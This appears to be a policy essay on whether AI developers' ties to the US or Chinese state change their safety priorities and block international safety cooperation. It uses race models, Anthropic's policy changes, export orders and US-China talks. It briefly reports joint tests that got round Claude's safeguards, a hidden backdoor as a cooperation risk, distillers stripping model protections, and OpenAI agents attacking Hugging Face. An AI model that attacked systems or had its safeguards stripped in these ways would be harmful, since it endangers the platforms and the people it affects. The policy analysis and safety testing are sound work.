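Manus's founders started the company in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus, for more than $2 billion according to press reports. On 8 January 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce said it would examine whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment. The Financial Times reported in March that the authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving China during the review. In April, the National Development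 and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited the purchase and told the parties to undo it. Meta maintained that the deal was lawful.

The ministry's stated reason was that companies which export technology or sell themselves abroad must follow Chinese law. The policy behind this is reasonable, since a country that trained the engineers and hosted the early work does not want a rival to acquire the results because the company has relocated. The US government screens foreign purchases of American technology companies on similar grounds. The two governments also used related legal ideas. US commerce officials treated a foreigner's use of Fable as an export, and Chinese commerce officials asked whether the sale of a Singaporean company was also an export.

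The evidence for travel limits is weaker. In February 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials reportedly feared that travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the Americans might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. They had in mind Canada's arrest of Huawei's finance chief in 2018 at Washington's request. The next month The Information reported that DeepSeek had restricted the travel of some employees and that its parent company was holding their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and advice to avoid a country is weaker than a ban. It is also not known whether the people concerned objected, so these limits are better evidence of an effort to control staff than of a disagreement.

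The United States and China differ most in what a company can do after the government decides against it. Anthropic published its complaint about the order of 12 June within hours, and it beat the Pentagon in one of two courts. China's Foreign Investment Law makes the result of a security review final, so Manus and Meta had no comparable route. The difference matters less to foreigners, however, because Anthropic's customers in Europe had no more say over the June order than Meta had over the decision on Manus.

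### What a developer can promise to foreigners

Anthropic refused for months to permit two uses of Claude, and its government punished it but never carried out the threat to compel it. When the government told Anthropic to stop serving foreigners, it complied the same day. Most developers can probably keep a promise not to do something unless the state is ready to force them, but they can keep a promise to provide access only as long as the state allows it. Much safety cooperation depends on access, since a foreign institute cannot test a model it is not allowed to use.

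Even Anthropic's refusals offer foreigners limited protection. Its rule on surveillance covered Americans, and the terms it had accepted for military users by January 2026 already permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. The limit on autonomous weapons does more for people abroad, who are more likely to be the targets. But Anthropic justified that limit on the grounds that Claude was not yet reliable enough, and a more reliable model could remove that reason.

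Some companies promise foreign customers that they will go to court. RUSI cites Microsoft, which told European customers in 2025 that it would litigate if any government ordered it to cut them off. Such a promise has some value against a long ban but very little against a short one, which can end before a court rules. Fable 5 was available again in less than four weeks. The D.C. Circuit took four weeks to deny Anthropic's emergency motion against the Pentagon's designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

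The quick reversal is evidence that this kind of national control does not last. The June order rested on one department's letter, and another letter ended it. Control over the release of frontier models is still mostly improvised. The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, by contrast, was still in force in late November, more than eight months after it began. It rests on a statute that an appeals court has interpreted in the government's favour.

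For a foreign government, though, an improvised power is not much better than a permanent one. A government that can withdraw an order in 18 days can issue another just as quickly, as Lutnick's letter said. ITPro quotes a research manager at the security company Black Duck who expected customers abroad to stay wary of AI services that can be withdrawn from the market, whatever happened to Fable. Anthropic proposed a statute with clear grounds and a fair process, which would make such orders rarer and easier to predict. But the statute would also give the government a lasting power to stop a release, and foreigners would have no part in the process unless the law gave them one.

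## Whether national ties change what a developer puts first

The second premise of the argument for concern is that a developer tied to one state gives more weight to beating a rival country, and less to safety, than it would without the tie. This premise is about a developer's priorities, which don't change when a government orders it to do something against its will. For example, Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026 because the government forced it to, and it complained the same evening.

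A developer that wants its country to stay ahead may still test its models as carefully as before, perhaps because it expects that a disaster at home would make its country lose the lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that a race between the United States and China would draw money away from safety research and leave less time for work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. But safety can also suffer without any tie to a state. The paper adds that ordinary market competition could encourage programmers to loosen restraints.

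### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race, and later work still builds on it. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

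A team receives 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. It receives 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, where *e* is what the paper calls enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The paper sets aside enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

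Suppose two teams choose the same level of safety, *s*, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Each then wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *e* more to it than losing if disaster is avoided, which happens with probability *s*, so the cut raises its expected payoff by ε*se*/µ. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the half of cases where this team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at *s* = µ/(2*e*), or at full safety if that figure is above 1. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(2*e*) when µ is less than 2*e*, and zero otherwise.

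When µ = 0.5, the most capable possible team's advantage over the weakest is worth half as much as dropping every precaution. At this µ, both teams choose full safety if enmity is 0.25, and there is no disaster. If enmity is 1, they choose a safety level of 0.25, and the chance of disaster is 75 per cent.

The paper also solves the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For two teams and µ = 0.5, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

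| Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0% | 73% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 1 | 75% | 83% | 83% |

Danger rises with enmity in every column, but by very different amounts. Raising enmity from 0.25 to 1 adds 75 percentage points to the danger when teams know nothing, but only 10 when each team knows its own strength, because the danger is already high. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today's developers compare released models on public tests and keep some stronger ones to themselves, so they are probably between the other two columns.

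The number of teams also affects the risk. With *n* teams and no information, the equilibrium level of safety is µ/(*en*), so four teams with an enmity of 0.4 are as dangerous as two with an enmity of 0.8. If a government merged its country's developers into one, the risk could therefore stay the same even if their hostility to foreigners doubled.

### Reading a national tie as enmity

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have no governments. They mention nations only when suggesting ways to lower enmity, such as building trust "between nations and groups". The claim that a tie to one state raises a developer's enmity is therefore an interpretation, though a natural one. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) includes a similar factor in a model of two countries. Each country's security is its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient". If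 safety work slows progress, a country that pauses alone becomes less secure, and both cut safety to the minimum. That result follows from the assumption that security depends on relative capability, so it is not evidence that governments think this way. The model also leaves out how a government's preferences might become a company's.

A further difficulty is that enmity is a ratio. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) explain that an enmity of 0.4 means a team regards another's victory as 40 per cent as bad as disaster. A tie to a state could change either side of that comparison. Suppose a company would lose 40 units of whatever it values if a foreign rival won and 80 in a disaster, so that its enmity is 0.5. A government shareholder might make the company care about national power and raise the first loss to 80. But the government also has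 to deal with the deaths and damage that a company can leave out of its accounts, so it might raise the second loss to 160, which would leave enmity at 0.5.

The claim that national ties change a developer's priorities depends on whether governments convey to developers more fear of rivals than of disaster. In 2026 the US government conveyed both. It stopped Fable 5 because it feared cyberattacks, and Trump said competition with China was a reason to keep development moving.

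The model also gives every team the same enmity towards every other, a simplification that Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge. National ties probably make enmity uneven. Bova and colleagues show that teams become less hostile if they share the prize. If the winner had to give half its profits to causes that all the teams valued highly (so that they thought a donation only 20 per cent as bad as a disaster), an enmity of 0.5 would fall to about 0.28. This would cut the chance of disaster from 50 to 10 per cent in the example with no information. A public wealth fund like the one OpenAI has proposed might also reduce enmity among American companies, because most of their staff and shareholders live in the country that would receive the money, but it would give DeepSeek no reason to mind an American victory less.

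#### Models in which rivals can respond

In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team chooses its level of safety once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the risk of disaster begins when the leading firm's capability gets ahead of it. If that risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, keeping pace with safety research is an equilibrium and racing is not. In between, both are equilibria, and what each firm does depends on what it expects the other to do.

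That middle range suggests that national ties could do harm without changing anyone's preferences. If national ties lead each side to believe that the other will race whatever happens, both may race, even though both would have slowed down had they expected restraint. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before anyone responds. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite, that knowledge of capabilities increases danger, but the teams in their model cannot react to a rival's later moves. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about firms that maximise profit, and say only that their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

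More rivalry may not always mean more racing. In the model, a firm's profits grow with its own capability and shrink with its rival's. The more a rival's progress reduces a firm's profits, the less both firms gain from racing together, and the better a joint slowdown looks by comparison. Either firm might still be tempted to break away from the slowdown.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a simpler game with a similar pattern. When players must be either always safe or always unsafe, mutual unsafety is the only equilibrium if the risk of losing everything through unsafe play is below about 52 per cent. Mutual safety is the only equilibrium above about 92 per cent, and both are possible in between. The main finding is that falling behind drives unsafe development. If this carries over to real companies, the pressure to be unsafe comes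 from a developer's position in the race, whether the company ahead is a domestic rival, as Anthropic is for OpenAI, or a foreign one, such as DeepSeek.

### What developers tell their governments

Models can show that the claim is coherent, but testing whether it is true requires looking at what developers with ties to a state have said and done. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects American companies' March 2025 responses to the White House's request for advice on an AI Action Plan. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Google said policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. Anthropic supported the effort to "maintain and strengthen America's dominance".

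The companies attached requests to these statements. OpenAI argued that state laws on AI could weaken the economy and national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment, and warned that an energy shortage might force developers to move abroad. Abiri calls the reasoning behind such requests the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the race. Supporters of a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation defended it on the same grounds. The House of Representatives passed the moratorium in May 2025, but it did not become law.

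This is good evidence that developers use national rivalry as an argument, but much weaker evidence that a tie to the state changed their priorities. The White House had announced that it wanted to "sustain and enhance" American dominance, and companies that want something from a government usually adopt its language. Most would like fewer rules and cheaper electricity anyway. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had a note ready for a 2018 Senate hearing that breaking up his company would strengthen Chinese ones, an argument with an obvious commercial motive. Abiri himself thinks the Regulation Sacrifice persists partly because companies want freedom from oversight. If so, they are using national rivalry to pursue a commercial aim they already had.

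The submissions also varied more than the term suggests. Anthropic wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly, which would be a kind of added oversight.

Abiri finds a similar pattern in China, where the statements come mostly from officials. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in 2018 to occupy the high ground in core AI technologies. When Beijing issued its rules for generative AI in July 2023, it dropped a general licensing requirement from the draft but kept security assessments, the registration of algorithms and strict controls on content. Abiri admits that the evidence for a link is circumstantial, since outsiders cannot see how Chinese officials reach decisions. In a speech to the Politburo in April 2025, Xi called AI a strategic technology and also warned of its "unprecedented risks and challenges".

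#### Whether talk of a race causes one

Companies may repeat the language of rivalry for their own reasons and still make the rivalry worse, as Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They consider the narrative of a race dangerous, in addition to the race itself, because it could encourage people to cut corners on safety and could increase the risk of conflict. They recommend describing AI in ways that encourage collaboration. Bova and colleagues avoid the word "race" in most of their paper for this reason. Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), which Abiri lists among the works that challenge the idea of an AI arms race.

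In the race model, enmity is a judgement about how bad a rival's victory would be, and people form such judgements partly from what they hear. An engineer who has been told for years that the other country's success would be a catastrophe may accept risks she would once have refused. This is plausible, but the 2018 paper is an argument about what could happen and does not measure whether developers that hear or use more of this language spend less on safety.

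### Google's weapons pledge

In 2018, Google gave up a Pentagon contract after employee protests. That year it also promised not to use AI for weapons. Abiri reports that it quietly dropped the promise in 2025. In a post that February, two senior Google executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, wrote that "democracies should lead" in a global competition over AI. Google explained its new position in terms of rivalry between states, which is close to what we would expect if national ties change what a developer puts first.

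The timing is also consistent with a commercial explanation. Google won its defence contract in July 2025, five months after the post, so that contract cannot have caused the change, but the hope of winning such contracts may have. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Anthropic's models since 2024. Google would have had reason to reconsider once competitors entered a market it had closed to itself, even if it had no views about democracies.

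It is also debatable whether the pledge was about safety in the relevant sense, because a company can build weapons and still take great care that its most capable models do not cause a disaster. Whatever its motive, the change was a loss for people in other countries, who are more likely to be the targets. The change was not inevitable, since Anthropic used much the same language about American leadership but later refused the Pentagon two military uses of its model.

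### Anthropic's promise to pause

The hardest case to classify is Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its best-known safety promise. The company had published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, in September 2023. The policy listed levels of capability and the safeguards each would require, and the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place in time. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

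Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that undertaking with a list of safeguards the company will maintain whatever other developers do, and a list of stricter ones that it recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to adopt alone. The stricter safeguards include security strong enough to resist most attempts to steal a model, even by well-resourced attackers. Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place, and it added regular public reports on the risks of its models.

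The policy gives a "collective action problem" as the reason. If one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. *Racing to the Precipice* follows the same logic. In its model, when every developer's capability is public, the leader's level of safety is its lead divided by its enmity, so a developer further ahead takes more precautions. An appendix to the policy follows this model closely. Under the appendix, if Anthropic has a significant lead, it will delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

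This reasoning concerns rival developers, and the policy does not distinguish them by country. Anthropic's other explanations are similar. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. On its face, the change came from commercial rivalry. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains the whole race this way. He argues that private companies with an incentive to gain market share may neglect safety without any encouragement from a state, and that fear of American antitrust law may also deter them from cooperating.

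#### How national rivalry may have contributed

National rivalry may still have mattered indirectly. In a post on the day of the change, Anthropic (2026) mentioned an "anti-regulatory political climate" and wrote that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth. A law binding all American developers would have solved much of the collective action problem. If Abiri is right that fear of China helped to prevent such a law, national rivalry was part of the reason Anthropic had to compete without one. But a developer with no contracts, no government shareholder and no patriotic mission would have been in the same position, so the ties did not cause it.

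Anthropic's leaders also think about foreign rivals. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that a pause in American development would hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". Willison (2026) describes him making a similar argument about authoritarian governments in the summer of 2026. So when the company writes "competitors", some of its executives may be thinking of Chinese developers as well as OpenAI.

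Pressure from the Pentagon probably doesn't explain the new policy, even though it took effect on 24 February, the day Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. The Pentagon was asking for fewer limits on military use, and nothing in the public record suggests that it asked Anthropic to give up pausing. If the company had been trying to please the department, it would presumably have given way on military use.

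The history of the pledge also favours the commercial explanation. Williams and Freund trace its escape clauses to the first version, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a catastrophe. The second version also let Anthropic loosen them if any other developer was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The pledge had come to depend more and more on what competitors did, and the 2026 change continued the trend. Williams and Freund already doubted that the company would ever pause. They disliked the new policy at first but came to prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise that Anthropic would probably not keep.

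Within days, the government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, which greatly weakened the company's contractual tie to the state while it faced the same commercial competition. If the tie had caused the change, Anthropic might have reconsidered the change at that point. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. This is only weak evidence that the tie didn't cause the change, because companies rarely restore a promise they have just justified dropping, and the US government still had jurisdiction over Anthropic.

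### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of rival AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that seems to contradict the claim that national ties change what a developer puts first. It warns that companies may soon automate AI research, and that AI could then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing progress. A copy from the following day has 1,171 names, including Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms* also mentions staff of Microsoft and Mistral.

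OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the letter as companies. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) quotes OpenAI as hoping to contribute to work led by the US government "alongside other labs". Anthropic welcomed the broad agreement that tools such as the ability to slow development are needed. Meta declined to comment, and Google did not immediately respond. OpenAI and Anthropic would hardly have asked the US government to help build an international means of slowing AI development if their national ties had led them to value beating China above everything else.

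The signatories supported developing a tool to pace automated research but did not offer to use it, and a company gives up little by supporting a tool that somebody may use later. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the text calls for neither a stop nor a pause, and that the signatories disagree among themselves. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan was better than a panicked reaction to a crisis.

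The letter also doesn't show that enmity is low, because even bitter rivals gain from slowing down together if each can be sure the other will do the same. In the example with two teams and no information, teams with the maximum enmity choose a safety level of 0.25, and each can expect a payoff of 0.125. If they could make a binding agreement on complete safety, each would expect 0.5. The signatories described the same position when they wrote that "each company—and country" was under pressure not to slow down alone. They blamed both kinds of rivalry and did not rank them.

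Developers may also have a commercial reason to support pacing. Fudenberg and Koh note critics' warnings that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. A leading developer might welcome a rule that stops others from catching up.

The letter is most useful as evidence of how the companies and their government relate. By the autumn the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for a slower pace, and Trump was citing China as a reason not to slow down. If both sides meant what they said, the government was more worried about losing the race than its leading developers were. Closer ties would then push the developers to move faster, as the critics fear. The evidence so far is that this pressure exists and that developers have felt free to argue against it in public.

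### How to tell the two causes apart

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into impatience, the harm that each developer's risks impose on others, and the contest itself. A tie to one state could intensify the contest by adding national prestige and security to the commercial prize. It could also weaken the pressure that comes from imposing risks on others, if the state held the developer responsible for harm to the public. The useful evidence would come from a case where a developer's national tie changed while the market stayed the same.

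A government stake could help test whether national ties change a developer's priorities. If the United States bought shares in OpenAI and Google but not in Anthropic, all three would still compete for the same customers. Researchers could compare how long each company tested its models before release, and how much computing power and staff it gave to safety, in the years before and after the purchase. If OpenAI and Google cut back on testing and safety and Anthropic did not, the tie would be the likely cause. If all three cut back whenever one of them released a stronger model, commercial rivalry would explain it. Companies already publish some of this information, and a government shareholder could require the rest.

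Comparing how developers react to foreign and domestic rivals that are equally close behind would also help. A developer driven by commercial rivalry would react to whichever company was taking its customers, while one driven by national rivalry would react more strongly to the foreign company. The two motives are hard to separate in the open market, because DeepSeek competes for many of the same customers as OpenAI. They are easier to separate in work for the US government, whose agencies are not allowed to use DeepSeek, so its releases take no business from American suppliers there. If a supplier still rushed a model to an American agency with less testing because DeepSeek had caught up, loss of customers would not explain it.

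The companies' own rules may provide a simpler sign of whether national ties affect their priorities. Anthropic's policy of February 2026 lets it move faster when any competitor with a highly capable model lacks strong safeguards, wherever that competitor is based. If a later version allowed this because of a careless developer in Hangzhou but not because of an equally careless one in San Francisco, national rivalry would have become part of the company's written policy.

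## Whether national ties obstruct cooperation on safety

A developer that puts safety first may still be unable to share anything useful with another country, because its own government forbids sharing or because foreigners do not believe what it tells them. How much national ties obstruct safety cooperation depends on which of its four main activities is involved, and a tie that prevents one may make another possible.

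| Activity | What has to cross a border | Ties that can block it | Ties that can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing one another's models | Access to a model, ideally before release and with its safeguards off | Export controls; military secrecy | A home government that has access itself and can bring in allies |
| Warning of incidents | A quick account of what went wrong and who may be affected | Military contracts; a state shareholding, which gives the government a reason to hide bad news | A law that makes developers report to their government |
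| Sharing safety research | Papers, code and people | Export controls; limits on staff travel | Public funding on condition of publication |
| Verifying commitments | Proof, such as records of computing power or visits to data centres | A rival state's control over chips; military use of the same data centres | Jurisdiction, which lets a state admit inspectors and punish false statements |

Military contracts make it particularly hard to share warnings about flaws in AI models. The American armed forces used Anthropic's models in the Iran war, so a flaw in Claude could also have been a flaw in a military system, and a warning about it would have shown a rival where to look. Control of inputs such as chips is a bigger problem for verification, because a Chinese developer that declared how many advanced chips it uses, and where, would show Washington which supplies to cut off.

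### What rivals could share

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) argue in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the danger of working with a rival depends heavily on the subject. They use "cooperation" to cover both coordination, in which countries state common goals and pursue them separately, and collaboration, in which countries do something jointly. The ministerial statement by 27 countries and the EU in Seoul in 2024 is an example of coordination.

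Rivals have several reasons to cooperate. Some risks are too large, and some technologies too expensive, for one country to handle alone. Rivals may also want to make each other's behaviour more predictable. A country that is ahead may give its rival a safety device because an accident there would hurt it too.

Against these benefits Bucknall and colleagues set four risks. Safety work may make AI more capable in general, as happened when developers began to train models on people's ratings of their answers. It may help a rival catch up. It may expose secrets about something other than AI, such as the weak points of a country's digital infrastructure. And a partner may use its access to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They then consider how far each risk applies in four areas of research:

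| Area | More capable AI everywhere | Help for the rival | Exposure of secrets | Chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ways of verifying claims about AI | Unlikely, though some methods may reveal unknown properties of a model | Small if checks cover only facts that both sides know | Inspectors may learn about hardware and security systems | A hidden flaw could let a partner fake compliance |
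| Protocols and good practice | Unlikely, since they write down existing knowledge | Minimal | None necessary if the parties avoid sensitive topics | None directly, but states may bend standards to their own interests |
| Shared infrastructure | Possible, because the tools have many uses | Limited, because all parties have the tools and can notice a rival's progress | Possible where it builds on national systems | Misuse of computing power; tampering |
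| Evaluations | Indirect, when developers aim for a high score | Possible through methods of drawing out a model's full abilities | Serious for tests of cyberattack skills, slight for tests of bias | Joint tests expose models and systems; shared question sets carry little risk |

They conclude that verification and protocols are the less difficult areas, though they do not advise governments to avoid the other two. Openness could reduce some of the remaining danger. For example, if rivals developed a verification system in public and paid outsiders to find bugs, a flaw would be harder to keep hidden.

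These ratings are for research, which is easier to share than the activities it supports. Two countries can design an inspection method together without letting each other's inspectors into their data centres. They can also agree on what counts as an AI incident, which Bucknall and colleagues recommend as a basis for compatible monitoring, without reporting any incidents. Testing a particular model, which would reveal the most about it to foreigners, is in the group where cooperation is harder.

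The four risks also come more from rivalry between countries than from a developer's national ties. A country would hesitate to show a rival how to draw out a model's full abilities even if the developer had no government contracts or state shareholders.

#### Researchers who publish together

Researchers have cooperated much more than their governments have. American and Chinese scientists write more AI papers together than scientists from any other two countries. In AI safety, Bucknall and colleagues found that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers and stayed ahead. Most American safety research still had no foreign co-author. The figures leave out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, and they count a paper once for each foreign country among its co-authors.

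Companies contributed too. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in China in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that greatly advanced the field.

This record shows that rivalry between the two states did not stop joint research, at least until 2022. It is weaker evidence about today's developers, because academics expect to publish their findings, while a company may treat its own as trade secrets.

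### Testing by allies and by strangers

British testing of American models is the best example of effective safety cooperation between countries. In November 2024 the British and American safety institutes published the results of a joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reporting that they could get round its safeguards in most cases. They published the results of a joint test of OpenAI's o1 the next month. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to fixes.

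American law applied to both developers throughout, and by the summer of 2025 both had defence awards. Neither tie stopped them from giving an ally's testers access. But the developers give this access voluntarily, and the US government can withdraw it, as it did when the order of June 2026 cut off the institute's foreign staff from Fable 5.

Foreigners can test many Chinese models without anyone's agreement because the developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 refused requests to make biological weapons less reliably than American models did. Criminals can also download the weights and exploit this weakness.

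Open models can also help foreign defenders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council that the safeguards on closed American models had blocked his team's attempts to defend itself, so the team used an open model from China, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

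Both governments have considered measures that would narrow this route. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Chinese authorities were discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most capable models, while Washington was exploring limits on American companies' use of open Chinese models. The Chinese measure would harm safety testing more, because an institute cannot examine weights that developers do not publish.

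### Barriers that developers set themselves

Companies also exclude foreign customers without a government order. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving any organisation that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from countries it does not serve, such as China, wherever the organisation operates. It explained that such customers might have to share data with their government or help its intelligence services, and that they might use its models for military purposes or to train competing models.

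This rule was mainly a response to ties with China. China's intelligence law gave an American company a reason to refuse a whole class of customers, though most of them may never have received a request for help under that law. A national tie can therefore reduce trust abroad even if the state seldom uses it.

In August 2025 Anthropic cut off access to Claude for OpenAI, a domestic rival, for breaking its terms, but it told Wired that OpenAI could still use the model for benchmarking and safety evaluations. It announced no such exception for Chinese-controlled companies. Commercial rivalry can't explain this difference, because OpenAI was a closer competitor than most of the companies the new rule excluded. But an exception for Chinese companies would have been harder to police, and Anthropic could have thought it too risky.

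#### The dispute over copying

Anthropic's worry about competing models has since become a dispute between governments over distillation. To distill a strong model, a company asks it a very large number of questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers. Developers distill their own models, but their terms usually forbid competitors from doing so.

In an April 2026 memorandum, the White House's science and technology office alleged that Chinese actors were running "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American frontier systems in this way. According to a Los Angeles Times report in May, the office also claimed that the copiers deliberately removed the original models' protections, but it did not accuse Beijing of endorsing the campaigns. The public evidence is an accusation by one of the parties, and the alleged motive is commercial.

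The copying of AI models hinders safety cooperation because a copier and a foreign tester both send a model thousands of difficult questions and keep the answers. A developer that cannot tell them apart has a reason to refuse both, and the more thorough the test, the more useful its answers are for copying the model. American companies also fear copying by one another, but they can sue in an American court. They depend on their government to act against a company in Hangzhou, so a dispute over terms of service becomes a dispute between governments.

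### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The presidents of the United States and China first discussed AI in November 2023, when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in Woodside, California. Their discussion built on unofficial meetings where experts discussed AI and national security. The Brookings Institution, a Washington research group, and Tsinghua University in Beijing had organized these meetings since 2019.

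#### Geneva and Peru, 2024

American and Chinese officials had different aims for their May 2024 meeting in Geneva. The American side, led by the National Security Council and the State Department, treated it as specialised work on AI risk. China saw it more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had done, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

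The meeting went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American fears of runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls, which Beijing regards as an attempt to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the Chinese naturally view any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". They had some reason for suspicion, since the United States was already restricting their supply of chips.

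In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed in Peru that humans would keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement may have been possible partly because it required nothing from OpenAI or DeepSeek, since governments run their own nuclear forces.

Sullivan urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but by his account it was not particularly interested. More than two years passed between official dialogues on AI. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), of Tsinghua University, called this gap remarkable at a time when incidents with frontier systems were becoming more common.

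#### The change after Mythos

Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm over Anthropic's Mythos, a model that was very good at finding software flaws, had led Washington and Beijing to explore an emergency channel.

Many people in Washington remained sceptical. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies saw "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks on AI governance, because they believed the winner of the race would take everything. Daniel Remler, who had taken part in the Geneva talks for the State Department, doubted that China was as uninterested in the most powerful forms of AI as it claimed, and thought it was just behind. The newspaper also described a wider American fear that China would use its weaker position to win concessions, as some in Washington believe it did when it joined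 the World Trade Organization.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry confirmed the agreement on 19 May and said the two leading AI powers needed to work together on development and governance.

Trade negotiators were now coordinating the talks on AI. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai described them as a relatively stable channel because they already met often, but predicted that their role would tilt the talks towards export controls. Asia Times (2026) reported that intellectual property would be near the top of the September agenda, along with the risks of frontier models. It cited Chinese commentators who thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand.

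Other contacts continued over the summer. On 25 August, Chinese and American officials and researchers met in Beijing for semi-official talks that included AI, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026). Domino Theory reports that the two countries' science officials met at a G20 meeting in North Carolina, and that both countries signed principles on emerging technologies.

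#### The incident channel of September 2026

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, held the first official AI dialogue under Trump in New York in September. Bessent said the United States had proposed that each side notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Roytburg notes that this proposal fitted poorly with the president's public position. Trump had just told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and on the day of his summit with Xi he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is".

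Amodei and Altman, who head two developers closely tied to the United States, asked the Security Council that week for more international cooperation than the US president publicly supported. Amodei proposed starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then building ways for governments to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system. Altman also asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents.

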